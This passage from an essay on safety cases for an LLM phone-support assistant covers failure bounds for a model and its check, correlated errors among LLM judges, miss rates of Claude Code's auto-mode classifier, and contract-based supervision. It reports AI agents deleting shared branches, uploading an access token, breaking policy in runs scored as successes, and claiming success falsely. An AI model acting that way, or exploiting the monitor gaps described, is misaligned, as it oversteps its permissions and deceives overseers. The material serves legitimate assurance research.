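   = P(model fails AND gate is imperfect AND gate fails)
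   ≤ P(model fails AND gate is imperfect)
   = P(model fails) × P(gate is imperfect)
   = pA × pB
```

The first line holds because a perfect gate never fails. The second assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect gate fails every time the model does. The third needs independence, which is reasonable here because the gate either contains a fault or does not, regardless of the request.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (2017). One urn contains every possible demand, and the black balls are the demands on which the first component fails. The other contains every program the development process might have produced for the check, and the black balls are the imperfect programs. Drawing from one urn does not affect the draw from the other. If both components are described by ordinary failure rates, there is only one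 urn, because the same demand determines whether each component fails.

If the model fails on 1% of demands and the gate has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 0.01%. If a second model replaces the gate and misses 30% of the first model's failures, both models fail on 0.3% of demands, thirty times that bound.

The company should observe the 0.3% rate if it handles enough requests, but the 0.01% is an average over two possibilities: a 99% chance that the gate is perfect and the product never fails this way, and a 1% chance that the rate is as high as 1%. An auditor who finds one ended contract that got past the gate should therefore not treat it as the expected one in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure disproves the claim of perfection and that the developers must then replace the component entirely.

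### Where dependence comes back

The bound requires knowing *p*A and *p*B, but assessors only have beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If the model proposes bad restorations in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the team understood the contract rules, and so trust the gate less too.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that both probabilities are 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance that the team misunderstood the rules and both are 9.1%. Each probability averages 1%, but their product averages 0.083%, by the same arithmetic as with the plain questions and the hints.

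Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* for causes that would defeat both components, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor. The bound becomes approximately *C* + *P*A × *P*B, where *C*, *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's estimates. In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, the first component fails once in 1,000 demands, and the second has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The total is 2 in 100,000, half of it from *C*. British assessors commonly refuse claims of failure probabilities below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, so in practice *C* often limits how low the bound can go.

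A related method, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts", makes no assumptions about how the beliefs are linked. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 1% and 90% confident that *p*B is below 1% can be 85% confident that the product's failure rate is below 0.01%.

A wrong end date in the billing database is the most likely common cause of failure for the phone company's model and gate, since both rely on that date. If one ended contract in 1,000 has a date that makes it look current, both will approve the restoration for that contract. That alone adds 0.1% to the failure rate, ten times the 0.01% bound. The company would gain far more from checking its records than from formally proving the gate's code correct.

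An incident in 2005 shows how a shared assumption can disable a working check. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. The chosen one had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety case, such as how much fuel is in each tank, and not just whether a component follows its own specification.

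### Nearly perfect checks

A claim that a gate is perfect is hard to support with tests. A gate that has passed a million tests may still have a fault that appears once in a billion requests. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run of successes need not increase confidence that a gate is perfect.

They therefore define a quasi-perfect component as one whose failure rate is below some very small number *ε*. If *p*B is now the probability that the gate is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

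```
pA × pB + ε × (1 − pB)
```

The new term covers the case where the gate is quasi-perfect, since the two components cannot fail together more often than the gate fails. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing *ε* small enough that a failure is unlikely over the system's lifetime. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in 50 years, so an *ε* of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures.

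If the phone company expects 3,000 requests to restore ended contracts over the gate's life, the same standard requires an *ε* of about 1 in 300,000. With the other figures at 1%, the bound rises only from 0.01% to 0.0103%. Tests can support a rate that low, unlike perfection, and a computer can run a short coded rule on millions of generated contracts in minutes.

### The cost of wrongful blocks

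A product that lets either component stop an action will also stop more actions that it should allow. Littlewood and Rushby treat these wrongful interventions as a separate kind of failure with its own costs. Multiplying does not reduce them, because one mistaken component is enough. The total risk is the sum of three terms:

- the cost of a missed hazard × how often demands occur × (*C* + *P*A × *P*B)
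- the cost of a wrongful stop by the first component × how often it makes one
- the cost of a wrongful stop by the check × how often an imperfect check makes one × the probability that it is imperfect in this respect.

Only the first term depends on how often real danger arises. Suppose the phone company gets 50 requests a month to restore ended contracts and 5,000 valid requests. Without a check, a model that fails on 1% of the 50 would wrongly restore a contract about once every two months. A check that wrongly blocks 1% of valid requests would leave about 50 paying customers a month without a phone, and any of them might need to call an ambulance.

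A gate can avoid this problem because it may be free of both wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks. If its date rule is right and the records are correct, it never refuses a valid restoration. A learned check will block some valid restorations, and the company has to measure how often.

### Errors that language models share

The 30% in the earlier example is a conditional miss rate, the share of the model's failures that the check misses. Measurements of shared errors suggest that 30% is realistic when the check is a second language model.

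*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong. A model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

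Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine were statistically equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. Some of these errors are debatable, because "wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli chose many items on which people were divided. Those items are still relevant, because people will also disagree about some of the assistant's replies.

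Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a share

```
p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

If both models have a 1% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they fail together 0.31% of the time. Both Kohli and Gorbett et al. measured correlations in a range that includes 0.3. Nearly all of the 0.31% comes from the correlation, and the second model misses 31% of the first one's failures. This is only a starting guess, because the correlation may be different for models that fail as rarely as 1% of the time.

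Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to choose a checker from another model family. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These error rates are high enough that accuracy matters about as much as correlation. If each model erred only 1% of the time, the same fall in correlation would reduce shared failures from 0.37% to 0.27%, so the advice may be more useful for a product that already works well.

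Pairwise correlations can also make a large group of models look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) defeated all 67 models tested, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No vote among those models could have produced a right answer to any of the 17.

A judge may also favour text from a related model. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families choose between pairs of answers. In a simple comparison, the Qwen judge's strong apparent bias came mainly from the quality of Qwen's answers. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, each family still got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge. Accounting for predictability reduced this effect by 61%, so the judges may favour text that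 is more predictable to them.

Other evidence is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, reports a similar preference for most related pairs, after comparison with human labels and unrelated judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no such preference in any of the three model families it covers. Favoring one of two acceptable answers is also less serious than missing a false promise. Still, the phone company has little reason to use its assistant's own model as the checker if an equally accurate unrelated model is available.

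### A learned check in use

Anthropic's Claude Code has a learned check called auto mode, in which classifiers based on language models approve or block the agent's actions so the user does not have to approve each one. In March 2026 Anthropic listed incidents of the kind auto mode is meant to prevent. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The check was on by default in several subscription plans by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

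The check has two stages, and gu-log (2026), a technology blog, reports Anthropic's test results for the first stage alone and for the whole check:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Whole check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Wrongful blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

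The second stage removes about 95% of the wrongful blocks but more than doubles the misses. This is probably a sensible trade for a coding agent, because a user who is interrupted on every twelfth action may well turn the check off. The 17% miss rate is suitable for a safety case because it comes from the agent's own failures. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%.

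The miss rate also depends heavily on the cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which permitted and forbidden targets were close together. The check missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked (115 of 142) and wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed. Neither miss rate is wrong, but a team that used the 17% rate for a product with many ambiguous requests would be far too optimistic. Learned checks are even less useful against deliberate attackers, who can search for inputs that the checks miss.

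A blocked agent also needs something safe to do next. Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a small language model to detect danger and choose a safer action (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2026). In simulated driving, it wrongly rejected only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible. But it recognised only 56% of the actions from which it would fail to recover, because it overestimated its ability to recover. The phone company's equivalent is to send a held message to staff, which is safe only if somebody answers in time.

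### Measuring the conditional miss rate

A team can measure this rate on its own product, but only with real failures from its own model. False promises that engineers write for the test are likely to be more obvious than the model's own, so they will make a check appear more reliable than it is.

The phone company could run its exact deployment on 20,000 varied questions about emergency calls and record the check's decisions without acting on them. People then label the replies without seeing those decisions. The results might look like this:

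| | Check holds the reply | Check passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No false promise | 396 | 19,404 | 19,800 |

The check missed 60 of 200 failures, so its conditional miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 37%. It also wrongly held 2% of the good replies, and these made up almost three quarters of the messages waiting for staff. The company should also calculate the miss rate separately for plain questions and hints, because the overall rate would change if customers changed how they ask.

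People have to label replies that the check passed as well as those it held. If the company uses a related model to find the failures, the count will leave out mistakes that both models make. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no labels. They give two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the shared error rate, but it misses cases where both models confidently choose the same wrong claim.

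If the check is a second model, measuring it separately from the first does not reduce the amount of testing. To show that the second model misses at most 1% of failures, the company needs about 300 failures with no misses. If the first model fails 1% of the time, collecting those failures takes about 30,000 questions. Running the whole product on that many questions without a failure would directly support the claim that it fails at most 0.01% of the time. With a gate, the company can support a similar claim using far fewer conversations, because much of the evidence comes from reading and testing the gate's code.

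The rate also has to be measured again whenever either model changes. Suppose a new version of the first model makes false promises in 0.5% of conversations instead of 1%, but the only failures it eliminates are ones the check already caught. The check now misses 60% of the remaining failures, and customers receive as many false promises as before.

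## Does evidence about the parts add up to a claim about the product?

The phone company can test its gate, its retrieval step, its model and the second model that checks replies separately, but its customers use all of them together. The safety case therefore needs an argument from evidence about the parts to a claim about the product.

Aircraft makers faced this problem around 2000, when they began to run several functions on shared computers instead of giving each function its own. Regulators certified an aircraft as a whole, so a change to one program could mean re-examining the safety argument for all the others.

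### Modules and contracts

In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001), Tim Kelly proposed dividing a safety case into modules that follow the structure of the system. Each module has an interface that lists the claims it supports, its evidence, its context, and the claims it relies on other modules to support. To join two modules, engineers match a claim that one relies on with a claim that the other supports, check that the modules' evidence and context are consistent, and record the match in a contract. If they later replace one module, the rest of the argument still holds as long as the new module meets the same contract.

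Kelly admits that the consistency check is easy to state but hard to carry out. For example, the phone company's retrieval team might have tested only plain questions, while the argument for H4 assumes that retrieval also works when customers only hint at what they want.

*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) approaches the same problem through assume-guarantee reasoning, a method of verifying programs in which engineers show that each component does its job provided that the others do theirs. In the support assistant, retrieval finds the right page provided that the model writes a sensible search query, and the model writes sensible queries and answers provided that it has the right page. Rushby warns that such circular reasoning can be unsound. The model has no page at the start of a chat, so it could write a bad query, and retrieval could then return the wrong page. Both conditional claims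 would still be true, but the customer would get a wrong answer. The usual remedy is to prove the first step without either assumption and let each later step rely only on earlier ones.

Certification is harder than verification because it also has to cover what happens when things go wrong. In Rushby's example, Concorde's tyres normally affect the rest of the aircraft through weight, grip and heat. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings, and no ordinary description of the interface would include that. Rushby concludes that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form, but may work for programs that share a computer if they meet further conditions.

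One condition for combining evidence about the parts into a claim about the product is partitioning, meaning a failed component can affect the others only by sending them bad data or doing its own job badly. Each component also needs "abnormal" guarantees, which state how it behaves after it or a neighbour has failed. One component's failure also must not cause a worse failure in the next, or a small fault could spread through the whole system.

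An engineer could write a contract like this for the support assistant's model, here with illustrative numbers:

```
ASSUMPTION   The prompt contains a current page on emergency calls
             that fits the customer's phone and location.
GUARANTEE    At most 0.1% of replies imply that a call will connect.
ABNORMAL     If the page is wrong or missing, at most 1% of replies
GUARANTEE    imply that a call will connect.
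```

A gate's contract could say "never" where this one has percentages. The difference runs through most of the terms that a contract might contain:

| Contract term | Can a model call meet it? |
|---|---|
| The output has the agreed format | Yes, in every run, if a validator rejects everything else |
| The component uses only the data and tools it has permission to use | Yes, in every run, if ordinary code enforces the permissions |
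| Correct inputs lead to a correct output | Only at a measured rate |
| The component fails safely when its inputs are wrong | Only at a measured rate, and only for the kinds of wrong input that somebody tested |
| Work on one task does not affect another | No, because the instructions for every task share one prompt |
| The guarantee still holds after a model update | No, because somebody has to measure the rates again |

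Model updates are a problem even for a framework designed around probabilities. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* says that the structure of the contracts carries over to a new model, but the probabilities have to be estimated again from new runs. Because a conventional contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, however slightly, the paper also proposes contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the failure. These would help when a retrieved page is nearly right, but they require a way to measure how far apart two meanings are, and nobody has a suitable one for language.

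Contracts work better for tool calls. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write contracts about the order, number and contents of an agent's calls, and ordinary code checks them. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only after approval and only up to 42 dollars. If the agent proposes a 50-dollar refund, the checker blocks the call and reports a broken guarantee. If the authorisation data are invalid, it reports a failed assumption. An investigator therefore knows whether to start with the agent or the policy service.

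Xiao and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Without the written procedure, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks, but the product blocked only 32% of the forbidden ones. Putting the procedure in the prompt raised blocking to 94% but lowered completion to 64%. With contracts, the agent completed 90% of the permitted tasks and the product blocked 98% of the forbidden ones. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45%, while the contracts still blocked 98%. This part of a safety case could therefore still hold if the model changed. But the contracts cover only what is visible in tool calls, and Xiao and colleagues leave harm in free text, which includes H4, to a separate check.

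Security contracts can also form a chain. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives five conditions that are together sufficient for this:

- The request comes from an authenticated source.
- An earlier component has established each guarantee that a later one needs.
- Security-critical context stays the same, or somebody can verify why it changed.
- No component gains authority along the way without a separate grant.
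- The action that the product carries out is exactly the one that it permitted.

For instance, if the gate approves restoring one line, the billing system must restore only that line. All five conditions concern authority and data, so a false statement about emergency calls could satisfy all of them.

Even if every component meets all its contracts, a hazard may remain uncovered. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, describe a program that estimates the fuel level in heavy road vehicles. The program cannot hurt anybody directly, but a wrong reading can leave a driver without fuel, and some large vehicles are uncontrollable without engine power. Graydon and Bate therefore agree with Leveson that engineers have to judge safety at the level of the system. When a component is built with no particular system in mind, its contracts are guesses about what a system will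 need, and nobody can prove that a list of assumptions is complete. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) derives the layout of a safety case from design contracts, but experts must still argue that the contracts are sufficient.

Suppose one module of the phone company's case shows that the assistant never opens an account until the customer has entered a code sent by text. Another shows that the product restores every line whose owner has paid and proved their identity. If a suspended line cannot receive texts, a customer who has paid never gets the code and stays cut off, even though both modules are correct. Kelly does not expect such cases to be covered by joining the arguments of separate modules, and adds further modules for combinations and interactions.

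### Adding up the evidence from 456 runs

Contracts combine claims about different components, whereas Huang combined several kinds of evidence about one product, using the 456 recorded telecom runs from τ²-bench. The assistant in those runs was an early-2025 model, so the results are about how evidence combines rather than how well current products perform.

Huang gives every piece of evidence a claim type:

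- An exact claim covers every run of a deployment, under stated assumptions.
- A count covers a named test set. It establishes a rule for that set if the rule applied in a minimum number of runs and the assistant never broke it.
- A bound on a risk limits the probability of a violation, with a stated confidence, for a named distribution of runs.
- A description, such as the share of failures that a monitor caught, does not by itself establish that a product meets a requirement.

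Huang then applied five methods in turn. The outcome test is the benchmark's scoring. The rule checker checks for violations of nineteen rules that Huang took from the company policy and troubleshooting guide. These totals exclude a twentieth rule, against mixing text and a tool call in one message, because the assistant broke it in 452 runs. The support check tests whether the assistant's own readings justified a top-up or a claim that a fault was fixed. The monitor is the version that Huang trained on outcome scores.

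| Method | Runs flagged | Total after adding it | Runs flagged by no other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |
| Gate | 30 | 407 | 0 |

The rule checker contributed most. It flagged all 30 restorations of lines whose contracts had ended, 22 of which the outcome test had scored as successes. The support check added only ten runs to the total, partly because it came after the rule checker, but 71 of the runs it flagged had passed the outcome test.

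The figure of 338 needs some caution because Huang used fault records that the assistant never saw to decide whether four of the nineteen rules applied. Those four rules account for 307 of the 540 violations, so more than half of the total may reflect information the assistant could not have known. The restoration rule is not one of the four, since the assistant had the contract record in its prompt.

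Two methods can agree without providing independent evidence. The monitor and the outcome test flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with about 93 expected by chance given how often each flags runs. The monitor was trained on the outcome test's labels, so its agreement adds little confirmation. By contrast, the rule checker and the outcome test flagged 178 of the same runs, close to the 171 expected by chance.

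Huang enters the results in a ledger, which gives each requirement a status:

| Status | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Established for the 456 runs | Seven rules, such as identifying the customer before changing an account |
| Established for every run of the gated deployment | No restoration after a record has shown that the contract ended |
| Addressed but not established | The other thirteen rules without the gate, including the one on restorations; supported actions; successful outcomes; timely warnings of failure |
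| Unaddressed | The overall risk of breaking the policy; restorations where the contract has ended but the record is wrong; any rule missing from the list |

The restoration rule appears twice because its status depends on the deployment. The product in the recordings violated the rule 30 times. When Huang replayed the recordings through a gate, the gate refused all 30 restorations. The claim is exact for a product that contains the gate, provided that every restoration goes through the gate and the gate can still access the record of the ended contract.

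The other results also do not transfer to the gated product. A recording is valid only up to the point where the gate refuses a call, because nobody knows what the assistant would have done next. It might have apologised, or it might have told the customer that the line was back on. The gated product therefore has one exact guarantee and no evidence yet on the other nineteen rules.

More data of the same kind would not settle whether a contract had ended, because two runs can leave identical logs when the contract has ended in only one of them. A checker that reads only the logs must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. The 49 runs that no method flagged have a similar weakness as evidence, because they may contain failures that none of the methods checks for.

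### Two bounds on combined risk

Suppose that of 1,000 conversations, 10 include an unneeded top-up and 20 disclose somebody else's data. If no conversation has both problems, 30 have at least one. If some have both, the number is lower. It can never exceed 30, whether or not the two problems are related. In general, for any two violations A and B:

```
P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
          ≤ P(A) + P(B)
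```

Repeating the step extends the bound to any number of violations. The chances that the individual bounds are wrong add up in the same way. With four bounds at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%, which leaves 80% confidence in the total. To keep 95% overall, each bound needs 98.75% confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, that raises the number of clean runs needed from 2,995 to 4,380.

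If each of three parts works 99% of the time, adding their failure rates gives at most a 3% chance that any of them fails, so all three work at least 97% of the time. Assuming that the parts fail independently raises this only to 97.03%. The assumption matters much more when harm requires a model and its check to fail together.

The bounds can be added only if they all describe the same deployment and the same distribution of runs. An exact claim adds zero to the total as long as its assumptions hold. A count from a test set can't be included until someone argues that the test set resembles real use. Addition is useful when the evidence comes from separate tests. If reviewers can check every run for all the hazards, the company should instead count the runs that contain any violation, since 2,995 clean runs would then limit the combined risk to 0.1%.

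A total can also hide the hazard that matters most. If one conversation in 2,000 concerns emergency calls and 1% of those contain a false promise, H4 adds only 0.0005% to the total risk per conversation, far less than a few unneeded gigabytes would. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* that averaging generated code's scores for function and security can conceal a catastrophic failure in either. The risk owner should therefore set a separate limit for each hazard.

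The other bound concerns what a company can infer from good outcomes. Let F mean that a run fails the outcome test and V mean that it breaks a rule. Every run that breaks a rule has either failed the outcome test or passed it:

```
P(V) = P(V and F) + P(V and not F)
     ≤ P(F)       + P(V and not F)
```

The second line holds because the runs in "V and F" are all in F. An outcome test can supply a value for P(F), but not for the last term, which covers the violations that the test passes. If a test passes every run, P(F) is zero, yet every run may break a rule. A low failure rate on the outcome test therefore puts no limit on the rate of violations unless somebody shows how the two are related.

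Of the 30 violations of the restoration rule, eight failed the outcome test and 22 passed. Running the same test on another thousand conversations would not have revealed violations like those 22. The inequality gives a poor estimate, since its upper bound on the rate of forbidden restorations in these runs is 55% and the true rate is under 7%. It is useful mainly because it shows which measurement is missing, and a company that can count the violations that pass an outcome test can usually count all of them.

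The gap appears in other models too, including newer ones. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from the original τ-bench. Between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes involved a violation, in what the agent did or in what it told the customer. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5 was also the judge and Cao and colleagues found faults in the benchmark's tasks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

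Many of these violations are minor. Xiao and colleagues found that 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful runs broke a rule against mixing text and a tool call in one message. With that rule counted, the model completed no task without a violation in all four attempts, but with the rule excluded it did so for 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains. A company should therefore decide which rules matter for safety before it looks at the rate.

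Some agents report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) points out that these runs fail the outcome test, so they never overlap with runs that pass it but break a rule. A company that dropped either the outcome test or the test for rule-breaking would miss one of these two kinds of failure.

### A safety case for the support assistant

The tree below covers all four hazards for the phone company's planned deployment. The numbers are invented, and a diamond marks a claim that nobody has yet supported.

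```
CLAIM  The assistant is acceptably safe for support with phone lines.
│  Context: the deployment planned for 1 March; a separate limit for
│  each hazard, set by the risk owner
│
├─ H1  At most 0.1% of requests to restore ended contracts succeed.
│   ├─ 1a  The gate refuses if the recorded end date has passed.  MET
│   ├─ 1b  Nobody can restore a line without the gate.            MET
│   └─ 1c  At most 0.1% of ended contracts look current.          MET
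│
├─ H2  At most 1% of top-ups go to customers who do not need them.
│   ├─ 2a  The gate refuses until the allowance is used up.       MET
│   └─ 2b  At most 1% of the top-ups it allows are unneeded.      MET
│
├─ H3  The assistant gives no customer's data to anybody else.
│   ├─ 3a  No record enters the prompt before an identity check.  MET
│   └─ 3b  Only the customer can pass the check.           TESTS ONLY
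│
├─ H4  No customer relies on a phone that cannot call for help.
│   ├─ 4a  Code sends a fixed warning after every restoration.    MET
│   ├─ 4b  At most 0.1% of replies about emergency calls
│   │      contain a false promise.                           NOT MET
│   └─ 4c  Customers understand what the messages mean.             ◇
│
├─ 5   The controls for one hazard do not cause another.   TESTS ONLY
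│
└─ 6   The tree includes every serious hazard and requirement.      ◇
```

Each leaf needs its own evidence, and an honest entry also states what would defeat the claim:

| Leaf | Evidence | Claim type | Level | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Code review; tests around the end date | Exact | Component | The rule is right | A wrong date field or time zone |
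| 1b | Audit of billing permissions | Exact | System | The audit covers every account and tool | A plan change that restores a line as a side effect |
| 1c | 3,000 ended contracts drawn at random, all with correct dates | Bound | System | Contracts that customers ask to restore are no worse than the sample | A delay in recording cancellations |
| 2a | Code review; tests at the limit | Exact | Component | Usage figures are current | A delay in the usage data |
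| 2b | 300 random top-ups from a supervised trial, none unneeded | Bound | System | Reviewers can recognise an unneeded top-up | Sales just before the allowance renews |
| 3a | Code review; tests with and without the identity check | Exact | Component | Records have no other route into the prompt | A retrieved document that contains customer data |
| 3b | 200 attempts by staff posing as relatives or former partners, none successful | Count | System | The attempts resemble real ones | A former partner who can read the customer's email |
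| 4a | Code review; tests of every kind of restoration | Exact | Component | Every restoration triggers the code | A restoration that the billing system records late |
| 4b | 20,000 test questions; 60 false promises got past the second model | Count | System | Reviewers labelled the replies correctly | The 60 failures already defeat it |
| 4c | None | None | System | None stated | A customer who takes "your line is active" to cover emergency calls |
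| 5 | 500 complete test chats; no customer entitled to service stayed cut off | Count | System | The chats include the combinations that matter | An untested combination of controls |
| 6 | A hazard analysis using STPA | Description | System | The analysts know how customers use the product | A harm that fits no branch |

The evidence under H1 adds up to show that the branch meets its limit, because leaves 1a and 1b contribute zero risk while their assumptions hold and 1c contributes at most 0.1%. The four component-level leaves all concern ordinary code. None concerns the model, because the tests behind 4b use the complete product. The safety case omits the provider's system card because the card describes the model in a different deployment.

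Leaf 5 covers problems like sending the code by text. Test chats with suspended lines would show that customers cannot receive it, and the company could email the code instead. That change would weaken 3b, since a former partner may still have access to the customer's email. The company would then have to repeat the tests for 3b, which the restorations team and the identity-check team might each have failed to realise on their own.

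Most of the residual is under H4. False promises got through in 0.3% of the test replies, three times the limit. At ten questions a day, that rate would mean about eleven false promises a year. The company could improve the model and its check, or it could stop the assistant from answering questions about emergency calls and send customers to an approved page. If it used the page, it would need to support only the smaller claim that the product recognises those questions. Neither change would provide evidence for 4c, which needs a test with real customers.

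Leaf 6 will keep its diamond, which marks it as undeveloped. Huang gives the example of true facts selected to mislead. An assistant might correctly list several countries where emergency calls work and omit the one the customer is visiting. Every statement would be true, every action would be supported, and the reply would break none of the written rules. To rule this out, somebody first has to write down that an answer must not leave out the customer's destination.

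Huang proves that adding a checking method never increases the number of unaddressed requirements, as long as the list of requirements stays the same. Discovering a new requirement makes that list longer, so a ledger may show more gaps as a company learns more about its product. A manager who rewards teams for having few gaps would discourage them from looking for more.

### Whether the tree is only paperwork

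A critic could reasonably object that twelve leaves, each with its own evidence and assumptions, require a lot of documentation for an assistant with a few tools. Kelly, who favours modular safety cases, acknowledges that safety case reports are often complex. The product may also change every week, and an engineer could use the hours spent on this documentation to test questions about emergency calls instead.

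Huang's study partly supports the critic. The rule checker found the 22 restorations that the outcome test had rewarded, and a company can run a rule checker without keeping a ledger. Good documentation also doesn't make people act on it. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby reviews several aircraft incidents, including the A340 fuel failure, and suggests that current development and certification practices may be insufficient without a safety culture.

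The reply is that a tree exposes gaps that a set of test results does not. A test report has no entry for a test that nobody thought of, so the phone company's product could pass every test while the company knows nothing about how customers read its messages. The tree shows this gap because 4c is empty. Listing the deployment and claim type beside each result also makes some tempting mistakes easier to catch, such as quoting the gate's exact guarantee for a version that lacks the gate.

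The structure can also save work after a change. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how an engineer can start from a changed condition, such as a payment provider's new access policy, and follow the branches to every contract whose proof relies on it. If the phone company changes its model, the tree shows that only the tests for 2b, 3b, 4b and 5 have to be repeated. Without the tree, the company would have to repeat every test or guess which ones the change affected.

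This reply holds only if the company keeps revising the tree. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) drew up two example cases, one for computer code and one for natural language, that show known challenges beside the claims they threaten. They expect some attacks to succeed, and judge a case by how well the product deals with those attacks and how the argument changes afterwards. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the case after each round of design or testing, a validator for regulators or accredited outsiders, and a registry that oversight bodies can search. Automatic updates would reduce the work, but they could produce an up-to-date document that nobody reads.

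The phone company can check whether its own tree has become a formality. It can record which releases the tree delayed or changed, starting with this one, since 4b is not met. It can also give reviewers a copy with a deliberate error, such as a bound measured on last year's model, and count how many notice it.
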